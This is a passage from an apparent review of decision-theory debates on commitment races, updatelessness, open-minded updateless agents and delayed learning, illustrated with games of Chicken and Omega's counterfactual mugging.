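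A prior can describe both outcomes of a coin flip without contradiction, but a given digit of π has only one possible value, so a world where it has another is inconsistent. The agent can give that world a positive probability only because it hasn't finished thinking, so its prior depends on how much thinking it has done.

*Open problem* lists some requirements for a logically updateless agent's prior. As the agent computes the prior more precisely, the prior must not start to penalise worlds for violating mathematical facts, or earlier and later versions of the agent will disagree about what to do. Yet the prior must also capture, in some sense, the consequences of different policies, and when the other players are programs, those consequences are also mathematical facts. In Chicken, the prior has to reflect that a committed driver makes an updateful opponent swerve, without yet settling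 whether this particular opponent is committed. Nobody has a general rule for separating the facts the prior needs from those it must leave out. As a weaker goal, the post suggests a prior updateless enough that the agent doesn't want to change itself.

Existing theories do not supply a rule for when to stop learning. According to Soto, theories like functional decision theory leave this question out because they take as given a prior over how computations affect one another. He also reports unpublished results by Diffractor, which suggest that updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run. But these results assume that there isn't too much information that an agent would be worse off learning, so they don't cover the cases that cause commitment races.

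One commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggests an agent that is updateless about its observations but updates on the results of its own computations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it would still pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging. It would lose money when Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin flip, but the commenter doubts such cases are common.

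Soto has two objections. Citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, he doubts that there is a sharp boundary between what an agent computes and what it observes. The commenter replied that an agent with a prior over universes and an observation channel can tell the two apart well enough, since observations are whatever comes through the channel. This seems right for a well-designed program. Soto's other objection is harder to answer. Other agents may keep exploiting agents that update on computations, and an opponent that foresees what an agent will conclude can commit accordingly. The commenter accepts losing some value this way to avoid the problems that logical updatelessness creates.

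### Whether information can harm an updateless agent

Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as scared to learn. He argued that an updateless agent reacts to new information the way its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant. It can read everything about its opponent and still go Straight if that was the best policy. Only an opponent that punished learning itself could harm it, and that opponent would lose by doing so. Soto agreed and said that he had caricatured updateless agents for illustration. The agent decides in advance whether its actions will depend on the information, not whether to receive it.

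StrivingForLegibility extended Yudkowsky's side of the argument. Agents race to commit only if they would rather not hear about others' commitments. But an updateless agent can always do what it would have done in ignorance, so information should never hurt it, and it has no reason to race. If it ever calculates that some information has negative value, the calculation will show a situation in which it would mishandle that information, and it can correct that part of its policy.

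This argument is sound when the agent evaluates everything by its prior. Let P be the prior and f* the policy with the highest expected utility under P. If the agent can make one more observation, it can still use all its old policies and also has new ones to choose from, so the expected utility of f* under P can't fall. This assumes that others respond only to the agent's policy and don't punish it merely for being informed.

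But the agent's actual payoff depends on which opponents it meets. The two drivers who both chose to be Firm, each thinking a Firm opponent unlikely, crashed and got 0, although either could have got 1 by responding to the other. Each would still have gone Straight after reading the other's program in full, because it had used its prior to choose a policy that ignored what it read.

The two sides agree that an updateless agent needn't avoid information, and that always making the best reply invites exploitation. They disagree about how to judge success. StrivingForLegibility's argument shows that an updateless agent, judging by its own prior, has no reason to regret getting information. Soto asks how such agents will do when they have different priors, some badly wrong, and must decide what to respond to before learning whether responding is safe. He calls the result a commitment race even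 if no agent avoids information.

StrivingForLegibility realised that Soto wanted a framework robust to the choice of prior, and asked whether every prior could lead to optimal behaviour given unlimited observations. Soto said certainly not. StrivingForLegibility then argued that updateless agents should do at least as well as updateful ones, because they can adopt an updateful policy whenever that looks best. This again holds only when policies are judged by the prior. An agent whose prior leads it to wrongly rank Firm above Yielding will also wrongly rank Firm above learning about the opponent and responding.

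StrivingForLegibility also pictured a real updateless agent as one that keeps improving its policy as it thinks and acts on the best policy found so far. This avoids settling on a policy too early. But the agent then updates on its own computations, and an opponent that can predict the improvements can exploit them.

Another participant doubted that deterministic programs could race, because a program that calculates its decision is only discovering what it was always going to do, so neither program decides first. Soto answered that the programs don't know the result in advance. A program that is still uncertain may believe that the other is simulating it, and that choosing Straight therefore makes the other more likely to swerve. If it believed that the other's action was independent of its own, it would have no reason to race.

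### Which priors lead to a handshake

An agent has to think about the others before it can shake hands with them. According to Soto, even agents that don't start out confident in one another will think about each other if they believe that doing so is unlikely to weaken their bargaining position, or that the gain from a successful handshake justifies the risk.

The simplified game of Chicken can make this more precise. Suppose a driver can either commit to going Straight at once or study its opponent first, and might face any of three kinds of opponent. A Stubborn opponent always goes Straight. A Pliable one swerves for a committed driver and follows the shared coin with anyone else. A Principled one also follows the coin, but goes Straight just often enough to hold a committed driver slightly below 1.5, like the fallback program described earlier. The driver's expected payoffs are:

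| Opponent | Commit at once | Study the opponent first |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 | 1 |
| Pliable | 2 | 1.5 |
| Principled | just under 1.5 | 1.5 |

Committing gains the driver 0.5 against a Pliable opponent, loses it 1 against a Stubborn one, and makes almost no difference against a Principled one. So the driver should commit only if it thinks Pliable opponents are more than about twice as common as Stubborn ones. If a Pliable opponent would respond to being studied by going Straight, the driver gets only 1 from studying it and should commit whenever Pliable opponents are more common than Stubborn ones.

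Confidence that others are cooperative is therefore not enough. A driver that expects everyone to be Pliable will try to exploit them, while one that expects everyone to be Principled will attempt the handshake. Before it studies the others, the driver has to expect them to be willing to coordinate but unwilling to give way.

Soto thinks logical handshakes between agents that can causally affect each other may be among the more likely forms of coordination. But he gives less than even odds that most superintelligent systems will settle on the same high level of updatelessness, share roughly the same veil of ignorance, and easily reach Pareto-optimal outcomes without commitment races.

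Yudkowsky expects such systems to be intelligent enough to coordinate. Soto replies that intelligence reliably helps with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. Beating a copy of oneself doesn't get easier as one improves, and he thinks bargaining is more like that, because smarter agents also find cleverer ways to get a larger share. By this argument, coordination may still succeed, but only if methods of coordination improve faster than methods of exploitation.

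*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, was more optimistic at first. It proposed that agents resist one another's influence by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and retreated to the narrower claim that, if both sides race and their commitments conflict slightly, the method might still stop the conflict from escalating into disaster.

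### Revising the prior when new possibilities occur to the agent

An agent that commits early may have failed to imagine something important, such as an opponent with an unfamiliar idea of fairness. An ordinary prior can't give such an opponent even a low probability, because the opponent isn't among its hypotheses. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider what an updateless agent should do when it later thinks of a possibility it had missed.

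A closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, and follows the policy that this prior would have recommended, as far as its past actions still allow. When it becomes aware of a new hypothesis, it adds the hypothesis to the prior, but it doesn't raise the hypothesis's probability for fitting what it has seen, as an agent that updates in the usual way would.

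In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first. She gets 0 if she goes Straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she gives way and it goes Straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor foresees her policy and makes the best reply, so it swerves if she always goes Straight. A "crazy" predictor goes Straight whatever she does. If the predictor is crazy with probability c, Alice's expected payoff is −10c if she always goes Straight and −1 if she always gives way, so she should give way if c is above 1/10.

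Suppose it hasn't occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy. She adopts the policy of always going Straight and expects the predictor to swerve. When the predictor goes Straight, she realises that it might be crazy. If she thinks she should have given this a probability of ½ from the start, her policy would have had an expected payoff of −5, so an open-minded Alice now swerves, while a closed-minded Alice sticks to her policy and crashes.

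The result depends on how she sets the new prior, which Macé and colleagues leave open. One popular rule is to keep the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses unchanged, but this doesn't determine the probability of the new hypothesis, on which her choice depends in this case.

### What open-mindedness does to commitments

A normal predictor would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice, but it can foresee that going Straight will make an open-minded Alice think of crazy predictors and give way. Against a normal predictor, open-mindedness therefore lowers her payoff from 0 to −1. Her commitment to go Straight now deters only opponents that can't change her mind by showing her something new.

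Macé and colleagues define another version, in which the agent keeps its policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable in this way. In the example, Alice then goes Straight and crashes into crazy predictors. They show that no version can always be both unexploitable and optimal under the revised prior. They prefer optimality, because an Alice who had thought of crazy predictors from the start and given them a probability above 1/10 would also have given way.

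In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo argued that commitment races would return in another form. If agents revise their priors when they become aware of new strategies, each has a reason to commit to a strange strategy so that others will take it into account and give way. Defenders of the proposal replied that this is no worse than bargaining with full awareness from the start, and that opponents gain only by revealing things the agent would have wanted to know anyway. The reply is less convincing if opponents can choose what to reveal, because they could point out the possibilities that favour giving way and withhold those that favour standing firm.

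Even so, open-mindedness makes early commitment less dangerous, because the agent can correct some mistakes afterwards. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that an agent's reconstructed prior would be harder for others to change than its ordinary, updated beliefs. A strategy that the prior already includes does not change it further. Open-minded agents may still want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues note that other agents might find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

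Another commenter, Dagon, argued that being able to revoke a commitment just gives up value, and that Alice should account for the risk of irrational opponents at the start. She could reserve some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of. This might make her more cautious, but it doesn't settle what she should do when she thinks of a specific one.

### Learning with a delay

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a broader argument for open-mindedness that covers learning in general, not just new hypotheses. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100, always because of the same coin flip. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 a week. Under the prior, paying is as good a deal in the hundredth week as in the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. Some readers accept this conclusion, and Demski came to find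 another example more persuasive.

In that example, the agent's prior gives equal probability to Earth and to a world run by lizards, who reward agents for policies that would refuse Omega on Earth. Suppose Omega visits Earth once, and its offer is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 to an agent that pays. If the lizards' reward is more than $4,950, an updateless agent refuses Omega, even after years on Earth without any sign of lizards. An updateful agent would soon stop considering them. Agents need broad priors to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior may contain many such distractions. One reader suggested that lizards with opposite tastes might cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the danger, but still expected imaginary worlds to influence the agent in many situations.

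Demski therefore considers a condition called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent chooses as an updateless agent would, but starts from the beliefs an updateful agent would have had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit as t does. If f(t) is half of t, the agent in week 20 uses the beliefs of week 10. It pays Omega for recent coins, whose results those beliefs don't yet include, but eventually stops paying for any particular coin. It also learns that it lives on Earth. Demski uses the condition to show what updateless agents lack, but doesn't commit to it as a requirement of rationality.

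Under this scheme, commitments wear off. Suppose two drivers play Chicken every week and follow the coin until week 10, when one starts always going Straight. The other uses f(t) = t/2, so it resists by going Straight too until week 20, when the beliefs it acts on first reflect the change. From then on it swerves. The stubborn driver gets 0 a week for ten weeks and 2 a week afterwards, while the coin would have given it an average of 1.5. If it values all weeks equally, it has gained overall once more than 40 weeks have passed since it abandoned the coin. A longer delay would deter more opponents, but the agent would also take longer to adapt to those that nothing can deter.

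Demski hopes that an agent can get some of the benefits of both approaches, for example by paying Omega a limited number of times. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replied that an agent making any single decision must still either use a piece of information or ignore it, and that no general test shows which updates are safe. These positions are compatible, since Demski is talking about a series of decisions. His later proposal, Geometric UDT, also uses the idea of a compromise between possibilities.

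The main objection to any such compromise is that an agent that updates may foresee its future choices, dislike them and rewrite itself to be updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. Such results rest on assumptions, as Demski acknowledged in the earlier discussion. For example, one reader suggested that deciding to build a successor that will act in a certain way may be evidence about different agents than the successor's own decision would be. An agent might then prefer a successor that reasons differently, even if both are updateless.
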